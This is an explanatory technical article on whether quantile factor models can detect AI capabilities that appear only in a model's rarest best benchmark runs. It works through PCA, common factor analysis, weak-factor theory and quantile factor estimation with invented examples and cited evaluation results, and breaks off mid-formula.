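# Can quantile-level factor models detect AI capabilities that raise only the highest benchmark scores?

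## What would a capability that shows only in the best runs look like in the data?

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains many test scores by a small number of hidden traits. It comes from psychology, but researchers now also apply it to AI benchmarks, the collections of tasks on which developers compare AI models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) reasons that if models that do well on one mathematics benchmark also tend to do well on another, and the link with their history scores is weaker, an analyst has some grounds for inferring a mathematical ability behind both results.

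Factor analysis usually works with average scores, and a capability that leads to success in only one of fifty attempts barely changes the average. Econometricians have developed quantile factor models, which estimate hidden traits from other parts of the score distribution, including the top. These models were not designed for AI benchmarks, but in principle they suit a capability that appears only in an AI model's best runs.

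The average success rate suits many purposes, such as choosing a coding assistant, but it can mislead about a dangerous capability, because a user who can retry and recognise a success needs only one. In one of the hacking challenges in Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead*, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or about $224 per success. Irregular notes that this reasoning is weaker where failure has consequences, such as when a failed attack alerts the defenders. Rare behaviour can also cause accidents without an attacker. As *PosteriorBench* (2026) points out, users call a released model more often than its testers did, and on more varied inputs, so behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release.

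### The table of scores

The data can be arranged in a table with a row for each task and a column for each model. A task is one exercise, such as fixing a bug in a program. A model is one AI system with a fixed version, tools and settings. Each cell of the table covers one model on one task and holds one or more runs. A run is a single attempt at the task and gives one score.

*Y<sub>it</sub>* is the score of model *t* on task *i*, where *i* runs from 1 to *N* and *t* from 1 to *T*. The letter *t* comes from econometrics, where it usually stands for time. In *Quantile Factor Models*, Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo (2020) applied their method to climate, macroeconomic and stock-market data, with a series in each row and a time period in each column.

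*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) has a table of this kind, with 100 software engineering tasks, seven models and five runs per cell, for a total of 3,495 scored runs. But most researchers who test AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) run each task only once, according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026).

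The same model can score very differently when it repeats a task. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. This is partly because language models normally choose each next piece of text with some randomness. Developers can set this randomness to zero, but when Bjarnason and colleagues did so and ran agents ten times on each of 500 programming tasks, the results still varied. Two runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and these small early differences grew into different approaches to the problem.

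So a cell is better thought of as a distribution of possible scores, from which each run is one draw. Take ten invented runs by one model on one task, sorted from worst to best:

20, 24, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 35, 38, 84

The ten runs have a mean score of 35. A quantile instead describes a position in the ordering of scores. For a quantile level τ (tau) between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is the score that a share τ of the runs do not exceed. The 0.5-quantile is 30, since five of the ten runs score 30 or less, and the 0.9-quantile is 38. If the best run had scored 39 instead of 84, the mean would drop to 30.5, but the 0.5-quantile and the 0.9-quantile would not change. Only quantiles at levels above 0.9 would fall.

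### Factors and loadings

A factor is a hidden trait that varies between models. A loading is the strength with which a task's scores respond to that trait. With one factor, the standard model is

*Y<sub>it</sub>* = λ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>t</sub>* + ε<sub>*it*</sub>,

or in words, score = loading × factor + error. The invented table below has three tasks and three models, with one run in each cell.

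| Task | Loading | Model A (factor 1) | Model B (factor 2) | Model C (factor 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a fault | 10 | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Port a library | 20 | 18 | 43 | 59 |
| Rename a function | 5 | 6 | 8 | 16 |

Porting a library has a loading of 20 and model C has a factor value of 3, so the equation predicts a score of 60. Model C scored 59, an error of −1. Scores on renaming a function depend much less on the trait, so the best and worst models differ by only 10 points on that task, compared with 41 on porting a library.

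The analyst sees only the nine scores and has to work out the loadings and factor values from them, which is possible because the rows rise and fall together. The units are arbitrary, because doubling every factor value and halving every loading would leave the predictions unchanged. With several factors, the prediction is the sum of each factor's value times its loading. Kearns writes the same model for a whole table as *B* = *LF* + *E*, where *B* holds the scores, *L* the loadings, *F* the factor values and *E* the errors. The rows in that table are benchmarks, whose scores summarise many questions. To study best runs, each row has to be a single task, because averaging over questions blurs an exceptional run before the factor analysis begins.

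The error term includes everything the factors don't explain, such as random variation between runs. A capability that succeeds at random in a few runs therefore ends up mostly in the error term.

### Best runs, best tasks and best models

The upper tail of a distribution is its highest part. A table of scores contains several distributions, and people use "upper tail" to refer to the top of at least three of them.

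One place to look is the distribution of runs within a single cell. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example in the spring of 2026 in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI gave Anthropic's model ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed 22 steps on average and finished all 32, taking over the network, in three of the ten attempts. The average alone doesn't show whether any attempt succeeded.

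Three successes in ten attempts is not rare, and the rate soon rose. When AISI tested a later version of the same model, it finished the range in six of ten attempts. By December the institute had built a harder range around a network with no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved that range in all 12 runs with its safeguards off. An average is enough to detect a capability once a model succeeds every time. A method that works on the upper quantiles would be useful earlier, while successes are still rare.

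The tasks on which a model does best also form an upper tail, and pooled percentages mix this tail with the one over runs. The four lowest-scoring models that Vrdoljak and colleagues tested earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. A figure of 2% could come from a model that always solves two tasks out of 100 and never solves the rest, or from one that solves each of the 100 tasks in one run out of 50. Only repeated runs on the same task can distinguish these models.

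*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts per cell, shows something close to both patterns. In one setting, an Opus model fully passed six tasks on all eight attempts and failed eight tasks every time. A Gemini model passed no task every time but passed 19 of the 25 at least once. Much of the Opus model's success therefore depended on the task, while all of the Gemini model's success depended on the run. The mix of tasks can also affect how the pooled success rate grows as models retry. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this growth follows a power law only if enough problems have single-attempt success rates close to zero.

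Finally, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied the best models. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, they collected the benchmark scores of several thousand models and estimated the 0.98-quantile across models trained with a given amount of computing power. For 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, their estimate was 0.54 on a set of hard mathematics problems. By that estimate, the top 2% of models score at least 0.54. A model could belong to that group by scoring 0.54 on every run, without any rare successes.

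An upper-tail capability raises only the highest quantiles of a model's scores across runs, because it succeeds in only a small share of them.

### A running example

In an invented example, 100 models each attempt 100 tasks once, giving 10,000 scores. Scores from ordinary runs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two thirds of them fall between 20 and 40. Fifty of the models also have a capability that adds 50 points in a random 2% of their runs, regardless of the task.

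To isolate the capability's effect, this example assumes that all the tasks are equally hard and all the models are equally good in their ordinary runs. Real tables are much less uniform. The standard deviation of 10 is just a round number, but the 2% is close to the success rate in the hacking challenge that Irregular priced at $224.

The scores of the fifty ordinary models form a single bell curve around 30. The scores of the fifty capable models form almost the same curve, plus a small hump around 80. The hump is as wide as the main curve but only 1/49 as high, so a reader could mistake it for a flat line on a chart of ordinary size. The mean score is 30 for the ordinary models and 31 for the capable ones. The quantiles compare as follows.

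| Quantile level τ | Ordinary model | Model with the capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| 0.90 | 42.8 | 43.9 |
| 0.95 | 46.4 | 48.7 |
| 0.98 | 50.5 | 61.9 |
| 0.99 | 53.3 | 80.0 |
| 0.995 | 55.8 | 86.7 |

The two kinds of model differ by about a point or less up to the 0.9-quantile and by little more than two points at 0.95. The gap then grows to 11 points at 0.98 and 27 at 0.99, because nearly all the boosted runs are among the best 2% of a capable model's runs. Quantiles well below 0.98 fall among the ordinary runs, which the capability does not affect.

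The example can be written as a factor model if the loading can vary with the quantile level. The factor *f<sub>t</sub>* is 1 for a model with the capability and 0 for a model without it. The τ-quantile of a model's scores is the τ-quantile without the capability plus the loading at τ times *f<sub>t</sub>*. The loading is 0.3 at the median, about 27 at the 0.99-quantile, and 1 for the mean.

Chen and Feng (2025), in *Universal Factor Models*, represent this idea with a random draw *U<sub>it</sub>* between 0 and 1, which one can read as the luck of the run. A draw of 0.40 gives the score at the 0.40-quantile of that cell, and a draw of 0.995 gives a score that only one run in 200 would beat. The loadings are functions of this draw, so the same factor can have little effect in most runs and a large effect in a few.

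The analyst sees only the scores, with no labels showing which models are capable or which scores were boosted. A capable model has on average two boosted scores among the 100 in its column, but by chance some have four or five and others none. The whole table contains about 100 boosted scores among 10,000, and they fall on different tasks for different models. Each cell holds only one score, so the analyst can't compute its 0.99-quantile directly and has to estimate it by combining many cells, on the assumption that a few common factors connect them.

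## What does factor analysis of average scores find, and what does it miss?

Analysts often estimate loadings and factor values with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the values that minimise the sum of squared errors over the whole table. The mean is the single number that minimises the squared errors for a set of scores, so PCA describes how average scores vary between models and tasks.

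### PCA step by step

The invented table of three tasks and three models is small enough to work through.

1. Put the tasks on the same scale. For each task, the analyst subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. The scores of 12, 19 and 31 for repairing a fault become −0.90, −0.17 and 1.08.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tasks. It is 0.96 between repairing a fault and porting a library, 0.98 between repairing a fault and renaming a function, and 0.90 between porting and renaming.
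3. Find the weighted sum of the tasks that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The weights here are 0.59, 0.57 and 0.57. This sum is the first component, and its variance, 2.89, is the first eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. Each rescaled task has a variance of 1, so the total is 3 and the first component explains 96% of it.
4. Apply the weights to each model's rescaled scores. Models A, B and C get −1.57, −0.24 and 1.81. The true factor values were 1, 2 and 3, so the order is right, and the units are arbitrary anyway.

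To find a second component, the analyst repeats step 3 and requires the new sum to be uncorrelated with the first.

Common factor analysis starts from the same correlations but splits each task's variance into a part that it shares with other tasks and a part of its own. In matrix form,

*R* = ΛΛ′ + Ψ,

where *R* is the correlation matrix, Λ holds the loadings, and Ψ has the tasks' own variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a common version, principal axis factoring, the analyst replaces the 1s on the diagonal of *R* with estimates of the shared variance, extracts the factors, uses them to improve the estimates, and repeats until the numbers settle.

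*One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of economic benchmarks for AI, uses common factor analysis instead of principal component analysis (PCA) because a principal component mixes the noise in individual benchmarks with the capability they share. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 13 models that also appear on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The average factor score from principal axis factoring, a form of common factor analysis, had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, compared with 0.28 for PCA. But a plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation than either, at about 0.86, so the result is stronger evidence against PCA than for factor analysis.

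The choice of method matters less in large tables, because noise in any one task has little effect on a sum over hundreds of tasks. Both methods start from correlations between scores, so they share the same limitation for a capability that appears only in rare runs.

### What studies of AI benchmarks have found

Psychologists have applied factor analysis to human test scores since 1904, when Charles Spearman proposed that a general intelligence underlies the correlations between different tests. The first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human scores, and usually more in the scores of AI models.

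Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, applied principal axis factoring to scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. They found a single factor that accounts for 75% of the total variance. Its loadings range from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance that the factor explains, which is 59% for Humanity's Last Exam and 89% for GPQA Diamond.

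These studies chose one factor using parallel analysis, which compares the data's eigenvalues with those of random tables of the same size and keeps only the factors whose eigenvalues are larger than chance would produce. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first eigenvalue is 9.53, or 79.4% of the total, against a cutoff of 1.79. The second is 0.91, below its cutoff of 1.57, so the study keeps one factor. A real factor with a small enough effect would also fall below the cutoff.

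Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the model-benchmark pairs have no score. For the 19 models with complete scores on five core benchmarks, the first component explains 90% of the variance. Two studies with more benchmarks or subtasks kept more factors.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
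| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Principal axis factoring | One factor, 75% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | First component, 90% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | Common factor analysis | Five factors, the first with 72% of shared variance |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Principal axis factoring | Eight factors, chosen partly to reach 85% of variance |

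Maimon and colleagues found eight factors, including general language understanding, comprehension of long documents, and precision. These factors changed little when the team left out 30% of the models at random. But the number of factors depends partly on the rule for when to stop adding them. Under the 85% rule, Haznitrama and colleagues would have needed more than the single factor they found.

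The results also depend on the scale of the scores. When Kearns converted the percentages to a logistic scale, which stretches differences near the top and bottom of the range, no single factor dominated, and the three largest explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. This change of scale alone produced almost the same split as a new statistical model that adds model size to the analysis, although Kearns credits the new model with removing the dominant factor.

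A strong first factor also need not reflect a single ability, because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over release dates, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. In Kearns's data, model size accounts for about 47% of the variation in models' scores on the dominant factor.

Krakauer suggests that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among models from September 2024 onwards. The later group has only four models, which is too few to establish a decline.

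When Krakauer subtracted the first component from the five core benchmarks, the subtraction itself produced most of the negative correlation between the remainders. Seven of the ten correlations turned negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as evidence of specialised abilities underneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so a model's five remainders must add up to about zero, which forces their average correlation to be close to −1/4. The positive correlations that remain, such as 0.59 between two sets of hard mathematics and science questions, are better evidence of a second factor.

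These studies all average scores before they look for factors. Kearns's table holds average accuracies, mostly over about 250 questions each. The testing software takes the multiple-choice option to which a model gives the highest probability, so these data contain no lucky runs. Maimon and colleagues average over three wordings of each prompt and note that this can weaken the correlations of tasks that are sensitive to wording. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) uses records of agents at work, but it also averages each model's runs before the factor analysis. A capability that produces a success in one run out of fifty can affect such an analysis only by shifting the mean.

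### How much of a rare success is left in the mean

The size of that shift follows from the relation between a mean and its quantiles. If *Q*(τ) is the τ-quantile of a model's scores, the mean is the average of *Q*(τ) over all levels from 0 to 1:

mean = ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *Q*(τ) dτ.

For ten runs, this is the ordinary average, because each run covers a tenth of the range of τ and so contributes a tenth of its score.

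Suppose that a capability raises the top share *p* of a model's runs by δ points and leaves the others alone. *Q*(τ) then rises by δ between 1 − *p* and 1, and

change in mean = ∫<sub>1−*p*</sub><sup>1</sup> δ dτ = *p*δ.

In the running example, the capability boosts a random 2% of runs (*p* = 0.02) by 50 points (δ = 50), so the mean rises by 1 point. Some of the boosted runs would otherwise have scored poorly, which spreads the gain over more quantile levels without changing the total. About 0.65 of the 1 point comes from levels above 0.95.

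The same relation holds for loadings in Chen and Feng's model, where a factor's loading on the mean is the integral of its loadings over all quantile levels. A factor like the capability in the running example can therefore be weak for PCA without being weak at every quantile level.

A capability that raises only the highest scores also raises the mean slightly, unless other scores fall enough to offset the gain. For example, an agent might try a risky approach on every task. The approach adds 50 points in 2% of runs and wastes time in the other 98%. If the wasted time lowers the score by about 1.02 points in each of those runs, the mean doesn't change.

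Even without such losses, the difference in means in the running example adds only 0.25 to the variance of the whole table, and PCA can treat only this part as a factor. The rest of the capability's effect goes into the error term, where it raises the variance of a capable model's scores from 100 to 149.

### When a factor is too weak for PCA

The standard theory of PCA assumes strong factors. With a single factor, this means the average squared loading does not shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows. PCA then recovers the factor more accurately as the table gains tasks and models.

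*Approximate Factor Models with Weaker Loadings* (Bai and Ng, 2021) relaxed this assumption by letting the sum of the squared loadings grow in proportion to *N*<sup>α</sup>, where *N* is the number of tasks and α is at most 1. A strong factor has an α of 1. A factor with an α of 1/2 might affect only about 100 tasks out of 10,000. Bai and Ng proved that PCA can still give consistent estimates of a factor's individual values if α is above 1/3, meaning that the estimation errors vanish as the table grows. The usual confidence intervals also need the estimates to follow a normal distribution, which requires an α above 1/2. *High Dimensional Factor Analysis with Weak Factors* (Choi and Yuan, 2024) gives a proof for factors weaker than this, in a setting where α can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

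At α = 0, the sum of the squared loadings stops growing as tasks are added, so extra tasks no longer make the factor stand out. In *Asymptotics of the principal components estimator of large factor models*, Onatski (2012) found that PCA is inconsistent for factors that do not clearly dominate the noise, so some error remains however large the table becomes. Onatski had already shown in a 2007 working paper that, with independent Gaussian noise, the estimates can follow a normal distribution and still be inconsistent, so normally distributed estimates do not guarantee that PCA has found the right factor.

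The capability in the running example is strong by the formal definition because it adds 1 point to a capable model's mean on every task, however many tasks there are. But a table with 100 tasks and 100 models may be too small for a 1-point difference to show. Onatski's theory is useful here because he developed it to approximate how PCA behaves in finite tables.

Random-matrix theory gives the signal strength at which PCA begins to work. In *The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of finite, low rank perturbations*, Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2009) proved that adding a signal to a large random matrix changes its extreme eigenvalues only if the signal exceeds a critical size. The eigenvectors, which give the loadings and factor values, have a similar threshold. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations* (2011) extends the theory to rectangular tables, with singular values in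 place of eigenvalues.

A table with one factor and no noise has a single nonzero singular value, equal to the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This number measures the size of the signal. If the noise is independent and has the same standard deviation σ in every cell, PCA can detect the signal in a large table only if it exceeds

σ(*NT*)<sup>1/4</sup>.

In the running example, the capable half of the models score 1 point higher on average than the rest, so subtracting each task's average leaves a signal of +0.5 in their cells and −0.5 in the others. The squared signal is 0.25 in each of the table's 10,000 cells, so the size of the signal is √(10,000 × 0.25) = 50.

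The noise variance averages 124.5 over the two kinds of model, so σ is about 11.2. Multiplying σ by the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10, gives a threshold of about 112. The formula ignores the difference in noise between the two kinds of model, and accounting for it would raise the threshold slightly. The signal is less than half the threshold, so PCA on single runs fails.

The shares of variance support the same conclusion. The difference in means explains 0.2% of the variance, less than the roughly 4% that the first component explains by chance in a table of pure noise with 100 rows and 100 columns.

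An analyst who knew that the capability affects all tasks equally could skip PCA and compare the models' average scores over the 100 tasks, but would still struggle to tell capable models from ordinary ones. The averages have a standard error of 1.0 for ordinary models and 1.2 for capable ones, about as large as the gap between the two kinds of model. If the analyst picked one model of each kind, the ordinary model would have the higher average about a quarter of the time.

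A larger table helps because the signal grows with the square root of the number of cells, while the threshold grows only with the fourth root. With equal numbers of tasks and models, the signal passes the threshold at about 500 of each, or 250,000 runs. With only 100 models, the analyst would need about 2,500 tasks. Averaging repeated runs within each cell would also help by lowering σ.

The estimate is still poor just above the threshold. For a table of *N* tasks and *N* models, with *N* above 500, the squared correlation between the estimated and true factor values is approximately 1 − 500/*N*. It reaches 0.5 when *N* is 1,000 and 0.9 when *N* is 5,000.

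Real benchmark tables also contain the strong general factor that the published studies found. If the models with the capability are mostly those that do well in general, PCA will attribute much of the extra point in their means to that factor. Even if PCA finds a separate factor, the loadings don't show which runs it came from. A minor improvement that added 1 point to every run would raise a model's mean as much as a capability that adds 50 points to one run in fifty.

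### A factor that leaves the averages unchanged

In the running example, PCA succeeds once the table is large enough. *Approximate Quantile Factor Models* (Liu, 2026) describes a case in which PCA fails however large the table is.

In a simplified version, one kind of model scores 29 in nine runs out of ten and 39 in the tenth, while a second kind scores 31 in nine runs out of ten and 21 in the tenth. On every task, both kinds have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 3, but the 0.95-quantile is 39 for the first kind and 31 for the second.

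The scores on any two tasks are uncorrelated. A score of 39 on one task identifies a model as the first kind, but that model's expected score on the next task is still 30, so there is no factor for PCA to find. In real scores, exactly equal means would be a coincidence. Nearly equal means are more plausible, for example when an agent's risky approach makes its ordinary runs worse. The difference in means could then stay below the PCA threshold in any table of realistic size.

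Part (a) of Liu's Proposition 2 gives the general form. A hidden variable *W<sub>t</sub>* is +1 or −1 with equal probability and affects all of model *t*'s errors at once. Once the value of *W<sub>t</sub>* is fixed, the errors ε<sub>*it*</sub> are independent, with a mean of zero and a variance that is the same for both values. The only difference that the proposition requires is in how often the errors fall at or below zero:

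P(ε<sub>*it*</sub> ≤ 0 | *W<sub>t</sub>*) = τ + *dW<sub>t</sub>*.

Here *d* is a positive number smaller than both τ/2 and (1 − τ)/2. Across all models, a share τ of the errors lie at or below zero, so zero is their τ-quantile. Within a single model, that share is either τ + *d* or τ − *d*, so *W<sub>t</sub>* moves the τ-quantile of all the model's errors in the same direction.

The covariance between a model's errors on two different tasks is zero, because both errors have a mean of zero whatever the value of *W<sub>t</sub>*. The covariance matrix of the errors is a constant times the identity matrix, as it would be if *W<sub>t</sub>* did not exist.

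Now suppose the analyst replaces each error with 1 if it is at or below zero and 0 if it is above. For a fixed *W<sub>t</sub>* these indicators are still independent, but their mean is τ + *dW<sub>t</sub>*, which differs between models. The indicators for any two tasks therefore have a covariance of *d*², the variance of *dW<sub>t</sub>*. The largest eigenvalue of the indicators' covariance matrix grows in proportion to *d*²*N*, as it would with an ordinary strong factor.

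Liu uses this result to show that uncorrelated errors are not sufficient for quantile methods, because a shift like *W<sub>t</sub>* acts as an omitted factor at level τ. The result also shows how much information PCA can discard. In the simplified example, where the two kinds of model differ by more than the proposition allows, any two tasks' scores have a correlation of 0, but indicators of whether each score is above 30 have a correlation of 0.64.

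## How does quantile factor analysis recover factors that averages hide?

In the last example, the scores on any two tasks were uncorrelated, but a record of whether each score was above 30 still separated the two kinds of model. Quantile factor analysis (QFA), which Chen and colleagues introduced, uses this kind of information. Like PCA, it describes the table as loadings multiplied by factor values, but it fits the products to a chosen quantile of the scores instead of the mean.

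For one factor and a quantile level τ, the model is

*Y<sub>it</sub>* = λ<sub>*i*</sub>(τ) *f<sub>t</sub>*(τ) + *u<sub>it</sub>*(τ), where P(*u<sub>it</sub>*(τ) ≤ 0 | *f<sub>t</sub>*(τ)) = τ.

The condition on the right makes the prediction equal to the τ-quantile of the cell. The analyst fits the factor model separately at each quantile level of interest, and the loadings, factor values and number of factors can differ between quantile levels. The factor model has no separate constant, so a baseline score shared by all AI models also counts as a factor.

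At τ = 0.99 in the running example, the quantile on every task is 53.3 for ordinary models and 80.0 for capable ones. A single factor describes these quantiles exactly, with a loading of 53.3 on every task and a value of 1 for ordinary models and 1.5 for capable ones. At the median, the corresponding values are 1 and 1.01.

### The check loss

PCA minimises squared errors, which leads to means. QFA minimises the check loss, which leads to quantiles. If *u* is the score minus the prediction, the check loss is

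ρ<sub>τ</sub>(*u*) = τ*u* if *u* is positive, and (1 − τ)|*u*| otherwise.

At τ = 0.9, a score 10 points above the prediction adds 9 to the loss, and a score 10 points below it adds 1. The larger penalty for predicting too low pushes the prediction up. For three scores of 20, 30 and 80, the total losses are as follows.

| Prediction | Total loss at τ = 0.5 | Total loss at τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.0 | 63.0 |
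| 30 | 30.0 | 46.0 |
| 43.3 (the mean) | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| 80 | 55.0 | 11.0 |

The prediction with the lowest total loss is 30 at τ = 0.5 and 80 at τ = 0.9, which are the two quantiles. Raising the prediction by one point reduces the loss by τ for each score above it and increases the loss by 1 − τ for each score below it. When the prediction is between 30 and 80, one score is above it and two are below. At τ = 0.5, raising it another point reduces the loss by 0.5 but increases it by 1, so the best prediction is 30. At τ = 0.9, the reduction is 0.9 and the increase is only 0.2, so the best prediction is 80. In a large sample, the reductions and increases balance when a share τ of the scores lies below the prediction, however extreme the other scores are.

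QFA chooses all the loadings and factor values together to minimise the average check loss over the table:

(1/*NT*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ρ<sub>τ</sub>(*Y<sub>it</sub>* − λ<sub>*i*</sub>*f<sub>t</sub>*).

### Why one run per cell can be enough

Each cell has only one score, so the analyst has to combine cells to estimate a quantile. This can work because a table of 100 tasks and 100 models with one factor has 10,000 quantiles that depend on only 200 numbers, one loading for each task and one factor value for each model. Each factor value is estimated from 100 scores, one for each task.

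Suppose the loadings are known and all positive. Dividing each of a model's scores by the task's loading puts the tasks on a common scale. A 59 on a task with a loading of 20 becomes 2.95, and a 31 on a task with a loading of 10 becomes 3.1. The factor value that minimises the check loss is the τ-quantile of these ratios, with each ratio weighted by its loading. If all the loadings are equal, this value is proportional to the τ-quantile of the model's 100 scores.

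The pooling would fail if the rankings of models on different tasks were unrelated, because a model's scores on other tasks would then contain no information about the cell in question.

Even when the pooling works, the error *u<sub>it</sub>* mixes luck with any lasting strength a model has on a particular task. With one run per cell, QFA can therefore show that a model has more very high scores than other models, but not that those scores would vary if the model were run again.

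### Fitting the model step by step

In practice the analyst knows neither the loadings nor the factor values. Chen and colleagues alternate between them, in a procedure that they call iterative quantile regression:

1. Choose starting factor values for all the models, for example at random.
2. Treat the factor values as known, and find the loading for each task that minimises the check loss along its row.
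3. Treat these loadings as known, and find the factor value for each model that minimises the check loss down its column.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total loss hardly changes.
5. Rescale the result so that the squared factor values average 1. With several factors, also rotate them so that they are uncorrelated and run from the strongest to the weakest.

The first section's table of three tasks and three models illustrates the procedure at τ = 0.5. If every factor value starts at 1, the first loadings are the row medians of 19, 43 and 8. Step 3 then gives factor values of 0.42, 1 and 1.37, and the next round changes the loadings to 22.6, 43 and 11.7. Further rounds change nothing. The sum of the absolute errors, which is twice the check loss at this level, falls from 70 with the first loadings to 16.7 with the new factor values and 10.9 with the new loadings. On a scale where model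 C has a value of 3, the estimates for the three models are 0.92, 2.19 and 3, compared with true values of 1, 2 and 3.

With squared errors in place of the check loss, the same alternation becomes a way of computing PCA. Steps 2 and 3 are then ordinary least-squares fits, and one full round turns the old factor values into

*f*<sub>new</sub> = *Y*′*Y* *f*<sub>old</sub> / *c*,

where *Y* is the table of scores and *c* is a number that affects only the scale. Each multiplication by *Y*′*Y* stretches the part of *f* that lies along the leading eigenvector more than any other part, so after many rounds only that part matters. This is the power method, which Harold Hotelling described in 1933, and it arrives at the first principal component from almost any starting point.

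QFA is not guaranteed to find the best combination of loadings and factor values. Steps 2 and 3 are each convex problems, so a solver can always find the best answer to each, but the joint problem is not convex. For example, a loading of 2 and a factor value of 2 predict a score of 4, and so do a loading of −2 and a factor value of −2. Halfway between these two solutions, both numbers are 0 and so is the prediction. Alternating between the steps can therefore stop at a point that neither step can improve, even though a better combination exists.

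Chen and colleagues say it is an open question whether such algorithms always find the best solution, but in all their simulations the estimated factors converged to the true ones from random starts. Liu started from the PCA factors instead, and points out that the theory applies to the best solution, while the algorithm may stop at another. A sensible precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starts and keep the result with the lowest loss.

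Belloni, Chen and colleagues (2019) take another approach in *High Dimensional Latent Panel Quantile Regression with an Application to Asset Pricing*. They estimate the whole table of quantiles at once and limit the sum of its singular values, which favours tables with few factors. This problem is convex, so the starting point does not matter, and the error shrinks at the usual rate for such problems, apart from logarithmic terms. But the analyst has to choose how tight the limit should be.

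### Choosing the number of factors

So far the number of factors has been known. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues fit more factors than they expect to need, usually eight, and calculate the average squared loading of each. They keep the factors for which this average exceeds

(average squared loading of the strongest factor) × min(*N*, *T*)<sup>−1/3</sup>.

This method, called rank minimisation, provably finds the right number of factors with a probability that approaches 1 as the table grows. For 100 tasks and 100 models, the multiplier is 0.215, so a factor is counted only if its average squared loading is more than about a fifth of the strongest factor's.

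That standard is hard for an upper-tail capability to meet. If the capability in the running example affected only half the tasks, the table of 0.99-quantiles would need two factors, one mostly for the level that all models share and one for the difference that the capability makes. If the analyst first standardises each task, as Chen and colleagues do with their real data, the second factor's average squared loading is less than 3% of the first's. The rule would discard the second factor unless the table had about 49,000 tasks and 49,000 models.

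The same effect may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found six factors at the median of their climate data and five at the median of their macroeconomic data, but only one in each at levels of 0.95 and 0.99. The shared level grows as τ moves away from the median, which raises the threshold for every other factor. The theory also permits lower thresholds, as long as they shrink towards zero more slowly than 1/min(*N*, *T*), but a lower threshold admits more spurious factors in a small table.

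### How accurate the estimates are

Chen and colleagues prove that the typical error in the loadings and factor values shrinks in proportion to 1/min(√*N*, √*T*), the same rate as for PCA with strong factors. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks and four times as many models. With 100 models, going from 100 tasks to 10,000 makes the factor values more accurate but barely changes the error in the loadings, because each loading is still estimated from 100 scores.

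The proof assumes that the errors in different cells are independent once the factors are fixed, and that scores are reasonably dense around the quantile. It also assumes that the factors are strong at the chosen quantile, which Chen and Feng describe as each factor having either a sufficiently large effect on that quantile or exactly none. A factor that is weak at τ = 0.9 breaks this condition even if it is very strong at 0.99.

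For confidence intervals, Chen and colleagues replace the sharp corner of the check loss with a smooth curve. The estimates then follow a normal distribution in large tables. With one factor and the same error distribution in every cell, the variance of a model's estimated factor value is approximately

τ(1 − τ) / (*N* *g*² *m*),

where *g* is the density of the errors at the quantile and *m* is the average squared loading. The numerator is the variance of an indicator that equals 1 when a score falls at or below its quantile. It is largest at the median, which would seem to make extreme quantiles easier to estimate. But the density falls too, and because the formula squares it, its effect is larger.

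For an ordinary model in the running example with 100 tasks of equal loading, the standard error of the estimated quantile is 1.3 points at the median, 1.7 at the 0.9-quantile and 3.7 at the 0.99-quantile. The last figure is approximate because, on average, only one of the 100 scores lies above that quantile.

### Separate factors for the average and the spread

Chen and colleagues give several examples of what QFA can add to PCA. In one of them, the first factor moves the average score and the second changes the spread:

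*Y<sub>it</sub>* = α<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>1*t*</sub> + η<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>2*t*</sub> ε<sub>*it*</sub>.

Here ε<sub>*it*</sub> is random with a mean and median of zero, and η<sub>*i*</sub>*f*<sub>2*t*</sub> is positive. If *Q*<sub>ε</sub>(τ) is the τ-quantile of ε, the τ-quantile of the score is

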